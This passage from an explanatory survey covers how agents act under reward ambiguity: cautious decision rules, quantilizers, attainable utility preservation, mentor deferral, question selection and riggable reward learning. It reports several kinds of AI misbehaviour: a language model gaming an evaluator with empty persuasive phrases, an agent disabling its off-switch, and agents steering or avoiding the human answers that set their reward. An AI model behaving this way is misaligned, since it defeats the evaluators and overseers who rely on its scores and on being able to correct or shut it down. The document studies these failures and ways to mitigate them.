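The test favoured Singha's agent because the annotators were simulated, and Singha programmed one of them to rate the traps erratically. The annotators therefore disagreed in the places the agent should avoid, whereas real raters might all be fooled by the same trap. Although the agent avoided the traps, it did not do the task well. Its true return of −4.0 was better than the ordinary agent's −19.8 but still negative. The formula also makes a bad action look better when its value is negative and uncertain. If uncertainty doubles the denominator, an action worth −10 rises to −5.

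### Evaluators that agree on wrong answers

Shared mistakes are easy to detect in maths problems because researchers can check the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems, without giving it the correct answers. An evaluator model read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability of the reply "Yes". When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as when it was trained on the correct answers.

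With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which seemed to exploit the evaluator's tendency to agree.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three models from other developers. This made the reward curve smoother, but the collapse still happened. The policy had found empty reasoning patterns that most evaluators rewarded.

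Averaging is the least cautious of the three rules, but the minimum has also failed in a similar setting. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested three judges, two from the Qwen family of models and one from the Gemma family, on wrong computer programs. Individually, they accepted 44.5%, 60.0% and 25.7% of the programs. All three accepted 16.4%, compared with the roughly 7% expected if their mistakes were independent. A rule that takes the lowest of the three scores would pass these programs. In the paper's main tests, where a policy had learned to persuade a judge, the minimum of three judges from three different families accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the best of three runs and 65% on average.

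### When every member makes the same mistake

A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* accounts for both the successes and the failures of averaging reward models. Suppose the same training procedure independently produces n reward models, and let r̄ be the average reward it would produce over infinitely many runs. The difference in true reward between a policy optimised perfectly on the mean of the n models and one optimised on r̄ shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many models.

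If the models are unbiased, r̄ is the true reward, and adding models brings the policy closer to the right one. If they share a bias, adding models brings it closer to the policy that is best for the biased reward. Even for unbiased models, the worst-case bound on the difference grows exponentially as β falls, so a weak KL penalty may require a very large ensemble.

The theorem covers only the mean, but the pessimistic rules can't remove a shared error either. An error that raises every member's score equally leaves the variance unchanged, so it raises the combined score by the same amount under every rule.

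The same limit applies to reward ambiguity. Suppose the household robot trains ten reward models on comparisons from the kitchen, which fit R1 (loose paper is clutter) and R2 (it is work in progress) equally well. If nine models learn R1 and one learns R2, shredding the papers on the desk has a mean score of 7 but a minimum of −20. A robot that uses the minimum puts the papers in the box, which is acceptable under both rewards. If all ten learn R1, perhaps because loose paper was usually rubbish in their shared pre-training data, every rule for combining their scores gives shredding a 10. The data are still just as ambiguous, but the models' scores no longer differ. The spread of the scores measures how much the results of training vary, which can be far less than the range of rewards that fit the data.

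In principle, PET could do better here. R2 fits the kitchen comparisons as well as R1 does and gives shredding a lower score, so the search for a pessimistic reward should move towards R2, if the reward model can represent it and training finds it. PET loses this advantage when the wrong reward fits the comparisons better than the true one. For example, if raters consistently prefer answers that merely sound confident, a reward with the same bias predicts their choices better than the true reward does, and the penalty for bad predictions steers PET away from the true reward.

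Handling an error of that kind requires evidence from another source, though sometimes only a little. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run but gave the evaluator the true answers to a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable with true answers for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with 1%.

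## Can an agent act well without knowing the right reward?

The household robot doesn't know which reward is right for the papers on the desk, but it can still look for an action that is tolerable under every candidate. Several decision rules do this, and they differ mainly in how they weigh a bad outcome against a missed opportunity.

### Worst cases and regrets

Maximin chooses the action whose worst outcome is the least bad, for example by judging each action by its lowest score across an ensemble of reward models. An action's regret under a reward is how far it scores below the best action under that reward. Minimax regret chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest.

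| Action | Value under R1, R2 | Worst value | Regret under R1, R2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shred | 10, −20 | −20 | 0, 24 | 24 |
| Box | 4, 4 | 4 | 6, 0 | 6 |
| Switch off | 0, 0 | 0 | 10, 4 | 10 |

An agent following either rule boxes the papers, but the rules disagree when caution could give up more reward than it protects. Suppose that shredding a manuscript lost only 1 point and boxing the papers earned only 1. A maximin agent would still box them, because the worst outcome of shredding is −1 and boxing earns 1 either way. A minimax-regret agent would shred them, because boxing could fall 9 points short of the best choice, while shredding could fall short by only 2.

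Minimax regret also needs no reference point, unlike the worst-case planner in inverse reward design. Adding 20 points to every action under R2 raises the best action's score by the same amount as the others, so the regrets stay the same. The units can still change the robot's choice. If the designer had written R2 in units ten times as large, shredding would have a regret of 2.4 and the robot would shred.

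A less obvious weakness is that adding an option the robot would never take can change its choice. In the version where shredding was a minor mistake, a third action worth −50 under R1 and 12 under R2 would raise the largest regret of shredding to 13 and that of the box to 11, so the robot would switch to the box.

Neither rule uses probabilities. A robot that was 99.9% sure of R1 would box the papers just as it would at even odds.

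### Mixing the average with the bad cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, point out that pure worst-case planning can produce absurd behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, starts from a posterior over rewards and maximises

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return in the worst cases),

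where the worst cases are the fraction 1 − α of the posterior in which the policy does worst. The average over them is the conditional value at risk, a measure borrowed from finance. At λ = 1 the agent ignores risk, and at λ = 0 it looks only at the bad cases.

If α is 0.9, the worst tenth of the robot's posterior for shredding is all R2. Shredding then scores 7λ − 20(1 − λ) and the box scores 4, so the robot shreds only if λ is above 0.89. If α is 0.8, the worst fifth is half R1 and half R2, averaging −5, and the threshold falls to 0.75.

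Brown and colleagues turn this objective into a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly. A laptop handled worlds with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds. In one test, the task was to decide when to replace parts in a factory's ageing machines without knowing what neglect would cost. The policy that maximised the average return never replaced anything, because neglect cost little on average. A policy optimised only for the worst 1% of cases always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so in younger ones. Policies between these two had slightly lower average returns but did much better in bad cases.

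In another test, the agent saw a demonstrator cross white squares and had to plan a route from a part of the map where red squares offered a shortcut. The most cautious policy avoided red squares when Brown and colleagues measured the agent's return relative to the demonstrator's, but took the shortcut when they measured the agent's return by itself. It took the shortcut because white squares might also carry a penalty, and the longer route crossed more of them. The most cautious route can therefore depend on which measure the designer chooses.

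*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous movements in environments whose dynamics the agent doesn't know. It reports large gains over other imitation methods when too few demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous. But BROIL doesn't guarantee safety, and it depends on the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues' cautious policies, which used the same kind of worst-case average, gained little when the posterior was accurate.

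### Measuring how uninformative the data are

An agent with no trustworthy posterior can fall back on the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli describe a reward-learning problem by its evidence and its application, meaning the job that the learned reward is for. A loss L(R, x) says how badly a choice x would do that job if R were the true reward. They choose the x that minimises

max L(R, x), taken over every R in the feasible set.

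When the job is to plan, the loss is the regret, and the rule is minimax regret.

They define the uninformativeness of the evidence for that application as the loss that remains after the best choice. In the desk example, it is 6. Another hundred comparisons of kitchen clips without paper would leave it at 6, but one reliable answer about the manuscript would reduce it to 0. It would also be 0 if the agent only had to match the owner's results in the owner's own house, because copying the owner exactly has no loss under any reward.

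Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower task of estimating how much better one policy is than another. It accepts demonstrations that may fall short of optimal by a known margin, and error-free comparisons of single runs and of whole policies. Among the rewards consistent with this evidence, Rob-ReL searches for the one that most favours the first policy and the one that most favours the second. These give the largest and smallest possible differences in return, M and m. Estimating the difference as the midpoint, (M + m)/2, minimises the worst-case error, which is (M − m)/2. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that some reward satisfies every constraint from the evidence with some slack.

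In the paper's example, a driver called Alice has preferences over three kinds of object on a road, and the learner has six pieces of evidence about those preferences. Given this evidence, the difference between two policies could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimates the difference as 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, and the true difference is 0.39. A method that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could be wrong by 1.64, twice as much. Because the range includes zero, the evidence doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers.

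Some problems have no robust solution in this sense. If the owner can tolerate a loss of at most 5 points, no action at the desk meets that limit, because even the best one risks a loss of 6. The designer then has to collect more evidence or settle for a weaker guarantee.

### Training on the situations that separate two goals

Minimax regret can also guide training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive the correct reward in training but learn to pursue something else. Its standard example is a mouse in a maze whose cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A policy that heads for the corner does almost as well in training as one that heads for the cheese, but fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

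Suppose the cheese is worth 1 point and lies outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best may stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general for training that maximises the average score. In minimax regret training, an adversary instead chooses the mazes where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible score, so a mouse that ignores the cheese soon faces mazes with the cheese outside the corner. They prove that a policy within 0.01 of the best possible worst-case regret loses at most 0.01 on average under any mixture of mazes, including mixtures it never trained on.

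In three grid worlds, agents trained the ordinary way learned the wrong goal unless informative levels made up at least about 10% of training in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. Agents trained with regret-based methods avoided the wrong goal even when those levels were rarer. With the strongest adversary, which could edit levels and calculated regret exactly, agents avoided it in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

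Computing exact regret requires knowing the best achievable score, which is rarely possible outside toy problems. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret using the best score the agent had achieved so far, training with the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training in a world of keys and chests. The agent seldom did well in the informative levels, so its estimated regret there was small and the adversary neglected them. An adversary also can't help if it has no way to sample or build informative levels.

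These results address a different ambiguity from the robot's. The training reward is correct wherever the cheese is, so the adversary only has to find the mazes where this matters. Training the robot on simulated desks would not help unless the simulator's reward scored shredding a manuscript correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they assume a correct training reward, and they suggest that future methods treat the goal as undecided in the rare levels.

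### Spreading behaviour over the candidates

An agent that can make several attempts can also use different attempts to satisfy different candidate rewards. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy by drawing n responses at a time and counting only the best response under each candidate reward. The objective, called ROSA, is the average of max R(yᵢ) over both the responses and the candidate rewards. Two responses that suit different candidate rewards therefore score higher than two that suit the same one.

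Suppose each candidate reward gives 1 point to a different response and 0 to all others. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the best policy gives the response rewarded by the likelier candidate 90% of the time when n is 2 and 75% of the time when n is 3, and otherwise gives the other candidate's response. Maximising the average reward would mean always giving the likelier candidate's response.

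ROSA did well when the judges were unreliable. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter language model on maths problems. Eight judges marked each problem, but only six, three or one of them had the right answer, depending on the experiment. ROSA outperformed training on the average mark and on two pessimistic rules, the minimum mark and the mean minus the standard deviation. When only one judge is correct, the minimum rule rewards almost nothing, whereas ROSA can keep some probability on that judge's answer. The test on unseen competition problems counted a success if any of several attempts was correct, which favours a policy that spreads its answers.

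This approach works poorly for the desk example. With the robot's own scores and n = 2, the best policy shreds the papers 69% of the time and boxes them otherwise. The objective counts the better of two attempts, but the robot can deal with the papers only once.

### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

Reward hacking comes from searching hard for high scores, so a designer can limit the search instead of repairing the score. Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that limits its search in this way, called the quantilizer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that is told to win money on the stock market and pursues that goal without regard for whether it causes a crash.

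A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as human demonstrations. It ranks the actions by the score the designer wrote down, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from that fraction at random. With q at 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser restricted to things people do. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property on which its safety rests:

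P(quantilizer takes a) ≤ P(people take a) / q.

If people's behaviour causes an average hidden harm of k, the quantilizer's average hidden harm is therefore at most k/q. Suppose that people tidying a desk shred a manuscript once in 1,000 times, that each shredding causes 24 points of harm, and that the written score ranks shredding highest. A maximiser shreds the manuscript every time, for an average harm of 24 points. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 shreds it at most once in 100 times, for an average harm of at most 0.24 points.

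The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful or why, but it limits harm only if people are already careful. If people shredded manuscripts a tenth of the time, the same quantilizer could shred them every time. The bound also applies only when the robot quantilizes over whole plans. If it quantilizes three successive decisions separately, each with q at 0.1, it could make a harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely as it is when people act.

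Carey shows that the guarantee fails when the written score omits benefits as well as costs. For example, people may sometimes rescue a manuscript from the bin, and such unscored benefits can offset the harm in the average. The quantilizer may then keep doing the harm without the good. If the omitted benefits and costs can both be unlimited, only imitation retains a guarantee. If only the omitted benefits can be unlimited, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimisation.

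Carey tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In all three, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the written score, and quantilizers did better on the true score. Only the quantilizer with q at 0.01 on the hopping robot clearly beat imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and on pinball, which was the only task where the theorem applied. Carey notes that real quantilizers learn from samples of behaviour and imitate them imperfectly, and the theorem leaves out both sources of error.

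### Preserving the ability to do something else

A designer who expects to correct the reward later can ask the agent not to close off options in the meantime. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call their version attainable utility preservation. The agent has a main reward R and a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, …, R_N. For each auxiliary reward, Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could collect if it took action a and then pursued that reward. The penalty for an action compares it with doing nothing, written ∅:

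R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose the robot has three auxiliary rewards, each worth 10 if it does nothing. Shredding the papers would change them to 3, 6 and 14, a total change of 15. Boxing the papers would change them to 9, 10 and 12, a total change of 3. If the main reward is 1 for shredding and 0.8 for boxing, and λ is 0.67, shredding scores 1 − 0.67 × 15/30 ≈ 0.67 and boxing scores 0.8 − 0.67 × 3/30 ≈ 0.73. The robot therefore chooses the box, even though it has no information about manuscripts.

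The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to discourage side effects in small grid worlds, such as one where a crate could get stuck in a corner. Their explanation is that the returns available under different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, a broken machine hinders nearly every plan that involves machines, including the right one, even though the agent doesn't know which plan that is.

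The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If an agent expects somebody to shut it down, hiding would increase its ability to earn nearly every auxiliary reward, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Even so, the version that learned by trial and error disabled its off-switch. Shutdown was two steps away, and the penalty compared disabling the switch with waiting over only one step. For a reward that valued staying on, that comparison showed a difference of 1 point, although about 250 points were at stake. Turner and colleagues propose comparing outcomes several steps ahead, which requires a model of the environment.

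λ is also hard to set. In their tests, the agent never finished the task when λ was above 1, because finishing ended the episode and cut off every auxiliary return. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) criticise the original method for offering no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee on the rate of harm. They instead raise λ after each harmful outcome and lower it after safe ones.

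### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines worst-case planning with a person who can take over. Its agent keeps a posterior over world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. The agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined posterior probability exceeds β, then follows the policy with the best worst-case return across those models. If the robot treated R1 and R2 as such models, it would select only R1 at a β of 0.85 and shred, but at a β of 0.95 it would also select R2 and use the box.

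A purely pessimistic agent would rarely try anything, so Cohen and Hutter give theirs a mentor. At each step, the agent samples a plausible world-model and a plausible model of the mentor, and uses them to estimate the return the mentor would get. It lets the mentor act if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case return is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the agent comes to favour the one that yields more reward.

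Their main safety theorem makes use of ambiguity. Take any event that has never happened, such as the loss of a manuscript. Alongside the true world-model there is a twin that agrees with it until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence collected before the event can separate the two, so their relative odds never change. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent does something else or calls the mentor. The probability that it ever causes the event for the first time is at most

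(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the twin's prior probability divided by w. If both are 0.01, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β of at least 0.999999.

The designer doesn't have to describe the event, or even think of it, but the agent's models must include the true one and be rich enough to detect the event. Nobody can compute the posterior over a class of models that rich. The theorem also doesn't cover a second occurrence, so if a mentor shreds one manuscript, the guarantee no longer protects the rest. Cohen and Hutter mention an earlier experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, which is a reason to doubt that a β this close to 1 would work well in practice.

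### Too many candidates, or too few

Critics of worst-case planning object that a broad enough set of candidate rewards makes it useless. Suppose the set includes R3, under which the owner wants nobody to touch the desk, so shredding and boxing are both worth −30 and switching off is worth 0. The robot then switches itself off under both maximin and minimax regret. Suppose the set also includes R4, under which leaving the papers next to a heater is worth −30 and either way of clearing them is worth 4. Every action now has a worst value of −30, so maximin can't choose between them. Under minimax regret, shredding and boxing tie with a maximum regret of 30. The robot can no longer distinguish shredding from boxing, as it could with only R1 and R2. Carey points out more generally that no strategy can assure good performance if the hidden part of the reward could be anything.

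Probabilities help here, because if R3 and R4 each had a chance of one in 1,000, the box's average over the worst tenth of cases would fall only from 4 to about 3.7, and BROIL would still choose it over shredding at moderate values of λ. But those chances come from the prior, not from anything the robot has seen in the kitchen, so the robot's usefulness depends on the designer's judgement that R3 and R4 are far-fetched.

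Leaving candidate rewards out carries a different risk, because a worst-case guarantee covers only the candidates in the set. With only R1 and R2, the robot boxes the papers and calculates that it can lose at most 6, but if R3 is right, the loss is 30. Quantilizers and attainable utility preservation do not need a list of candidates. Quantilizers rely instead on people's ordinary behaviour being safe, and attainable utility preservation relies on random goals being affected by the same damage as the real one.

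Evidence can also remove the true reward from the feasible set. If the robot treats the owner's comparisons as error-free, one mistaken choice excludes the true reward, and later evidence can't restore it because new evidence only shrinks the set. For demonstrations, Lazzati and Metelli's framework can allow for errors by keeping every reward under which the demonstrator came within t points of the best possible return. A larger t makes the set more likely to contain the true reward, but it also admits more false rewards and so can raise the loss the robot has to plan for.

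## When does asking people settle the matter?

Cautious decision rules help a robot act under uncertainty, but a robot that can ask its owner about the papers may be able to remove the uncertainty. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the robot does and the benefit exceeds the trouble of getting it.

### What an answer is worth

Let p be the probability of R1, under which loose paper is clutter. Without asking, the robot can shred the papers, which earns an average of 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20 points, or box them, which earns 4. If it asks first and the owner answers correctly, it shreds under R1 and boxes under R2, which earns an average of 10p + 4(1 − p) = 6p + 4. Subtracting 1 point for interrupting the owner leaves 6p + 3.

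| Probability of R1 | Best action without asking | Asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Box: 4 | 3.6 |
| 0.50 | Box: 4 | 6 |
| 0.80 | Box or shred: 4 | 7.8 |
| 0.90 | Shred: 7 | 8.4 |
| 0.98 | Shred: 9.4 | 8.9 |

Asking beats boxing if p is above 1/6. It beats shredding if 6p + 3 is more than 30p − 20, so p must be below 23/24, or about 96%. Above that, the robot shreds without asking, despite a small chance of destroying a manuscript.

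Before subtracting the penalty for asking, an answer adds the most at p = 0.8, where it is worth 4.8 points. At p = 0.5 the robot is more uncertain, but the answer adds only 3 points, because the robot would otherwise box the papers and expects to lose less by doing so. An answer that resolves more uncertainty therefore doesn't always improve the decision more.

Mistaken answers lower the value of asking. If the owner gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, asking at p = 0.9 yields 8.4 − 7.8e, so asking is worthwhile only if e is below about 18%.

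### Choosing the question

A robot with many candidate rewards also has to decide what to ask. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that is learning how fast to move and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would split the possibilities in half, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart.

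Volume removal, a popular method for choosing questions, scores each question by 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible answers, so it favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict. A choice between two identical clips gets the highest possible score, 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, although the answer reveals nothing.

Bıyık and colleagues instead maximise the expected information gain,

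uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the robot knew the reward,

where entropy, in bits, measures the uncertainty. If the household robot considers R1 and R2 equally likely, its owner's choice between the newspaper clips is a toss-up to the robot, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who knew the reward could predict the choice with 90% confidence, which leaves 0.47 bits. The question therefore gains 0.53 bits. For identical clips the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. It is also zero for kitchen clips without paper, because R1 and R2 predict the same answers.

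Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the robot picks the most informative question at each step. Bıyık and colleagues prove that with three times as many questions, this greedy method gains at least 95% as much information as the best sequence, if the robot chooses from a finite set and calculates the gains exactly. They also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and prove that the robot should stop asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. In their user study with a real robot, people found the questions chosen for information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal.

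Other criteria give more weight to the consequences of a mistake. *APReL* (2021), a software library for choosing preference questions, includes one that has people compare the best behaviours under two candidate rewards when acting on the wrong reward would cause high regret.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) applies information gain to the designer's task of writing a reward. In the paper's example, Alice adjusts the reward for a flight-booking agent until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. Because the agent never wrongly chose an overnight flight, she forgets to penalise them, and it later books one. Inverse reward design would learn only that the $7 flight was best, and nothing about overnight flights.

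The active version asks Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither, but she prefers the second, so the agent learns that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. Comparing inferior options lets the agent learn about trade-offs that it could not infer from her favourite option alone.

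Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on a flight-booking task and a grid with hot and cold objects. In one experiment, five answers to small questions, even randomly chosen ones, were enough to produce better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing questions by information gain improved the results further.

These robots could calculate their exact posterior over a million candidate rewards. Language reward models offer only rough uncertainty estimates. In Gleave and Irving's tests, using ensemble disagreement to choose which comparisons to label did no better than choosing at random.

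### One bit of feedback in CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and pits. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" described what earned the reward equally well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles well but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

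They then made the end wall passable to test whether the agent was aiming for the wall or just going right. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. A different part of the system, which predicts future reward, gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

More varied training helps if the designer foresees the problem. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

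Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, built an agent that could handle the ambiguity after training. It worked as follows:

1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end.
2. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and recorded the first 50 steps of each.
3. An algorithm called ACE compared these recordings with the training data and produced two candidate rewards. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
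4. A person saw one high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the correct one, which gave the agent one bit of information.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested a version that skipped the question and maximised the average of the two candidates.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
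| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Both candidates, averaged | 65.42% |
| Both candidates, one question | 71.70% |

The standard agent's score is less impressive than it looks because an agent that just moves right often reaches the coin by accident. Keeping both candidates added about 6.3 percentage points to that score, and asking added another 6.3.

The question was easy because ACE had already narrowed the possibilities to two and found images that distinguished them. Armstrong and colleagues tested ACE on only one game, and because it is proprietary, outsiders can't check how much it relies on features of that game. Unlike the standard agent, their agent also practised on levels with randomly placed coins, so some of its advantage may come from practice. Even with the right reward, their agent missed the coin in 28% of levels.

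### Assistants that weigh the cost of a question

People's requests to language models are often ambiguous too. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant, REVOIR, that makes the same calculation as the robot at the desk. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then imagines how the user would answer a question under each interpretation, and how good its next action would be after that answer. REVOIR asks only if

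expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer > value of acting now.

One test of REVOIR used simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users whose profiles it had as examples. An assistant fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked.

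In another test, on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that maximised information gain. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, the two gave answers of similar quality when the assistant's first answer was final, but the information-gain version asked more questions. When users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions, because a correction provides the same information as a reply. This reduction depends on mistakes being easy to reverse, so it would not apply to shredding.

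Giving ordinary assistants more time to reason did not have the same effect. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, apparently because it spent the extra effort working on its answer instead of checking whether it had understood the request.

Language models simulated the users in these experiments. In 72 of 89 cases, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only because it leads to a second one.

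### Asking before a step that can't be undone

An agent can also ask what to do without asking about rewards. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that must avoid irreparable mistakes and can consult a mentor. They prove that, in general, such an agent either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of policies that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can ask less and less often while its risk approaches the mentor's.

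*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that also have to do their job well. At each step, the agent predicts what the mentor would do. If the mentor has taken that action in a similar state, the agent takes it too; otherwise, it asks for help and copies the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

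The guarantee relies on an assumption called local generalisation, which says that an action the mentor took in one state is nearly as good as the mentor's own choice in a similar state. More exactly, the difference is at most a constant times the distance between the states. Over T steps, both the number of questions and the reward lost relative to the mentor then grow roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

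where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Both therefore shrink as a share of T, but very slowly if n is large. Ignoring constants, an agent taking a million steps would ask about 32,000 times if n is 1 and about 530,000 times if n is 10.

This agent acts acceptably without ever observing a reward or resolving the reward ambiguity. It also inherits the mentor's mistakes, since the guarantee is only relative to the mentor. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are.

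CoinRun shows how hard it is to recognise an unfamiliar state. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent that had learned to go right ask for help from another agent, trained with randomly placed coins. It asked either when it was unsure which action to take or when a separate detector flagged the scene as unusual. Help improved its score, but asking at random moments worked better than asking when unsure and about as well as using the best detector. When it asked based on its own uncertainty, the agent mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

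Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The controller that received the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the original agent's internal representation of the scene. It asked less often when a coin was visible (6.1%) than when none was (13.4%), and had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The original agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, so its internal state didn't indicate that a coin in the middle of a level was unusual.

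### When the agent can steer the answer

So far, the agent has treated the person's answer as evidence about a reward that is already fixed. If the agent instead treats the answer as determining which reward is right, it has a reason to seek the answer that is easiest to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem for agents that learn a reward and maximise it at the same time.

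In one example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1. Whether the child can steer the answer depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

| What the child expects | Type of learning |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, with equal chances of "banker" and "doctor" | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
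| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

Learning is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. When the parents agree, asking either of them reveals the same fact.

Learning is unriggable if no policy can change the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with. In symbols,

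Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R

must be the same for every policy π, where h is a complete history of actions and observations. This must also hold from any later point onwards. When the parents answer independently, the average is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks. But if they would disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career, so the learning is influenceable.

If the mother is certain to say "banker", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking her also loses the child 1 point under either career. The child still asks her, because being a banker then gives 10 − 1 = 9 points and being a doctor gives only 1, even though asking the father would be better under both rewards. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with unriggable learning never accepts a loss that is certain under every candidate reward. With riggable learning, there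 is always a way to reassign the candidate rewards so that the agent accepts such a loss.

Agents can also avoid asking. In a small grid world, the agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Unless it asked, its learning rule treated the two careers as equally likely, so it went directly to the banker's money, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points. Under the doctor reward, it got −0.1 points when it could have got 0.9.

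An agent can manipulate even an unriggable learning process. For example, a chess agent might get a point if its side wins, after a coin toss decides which side it plays. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. Each reward still has a 50% chance of being the one that applies, so the learning is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

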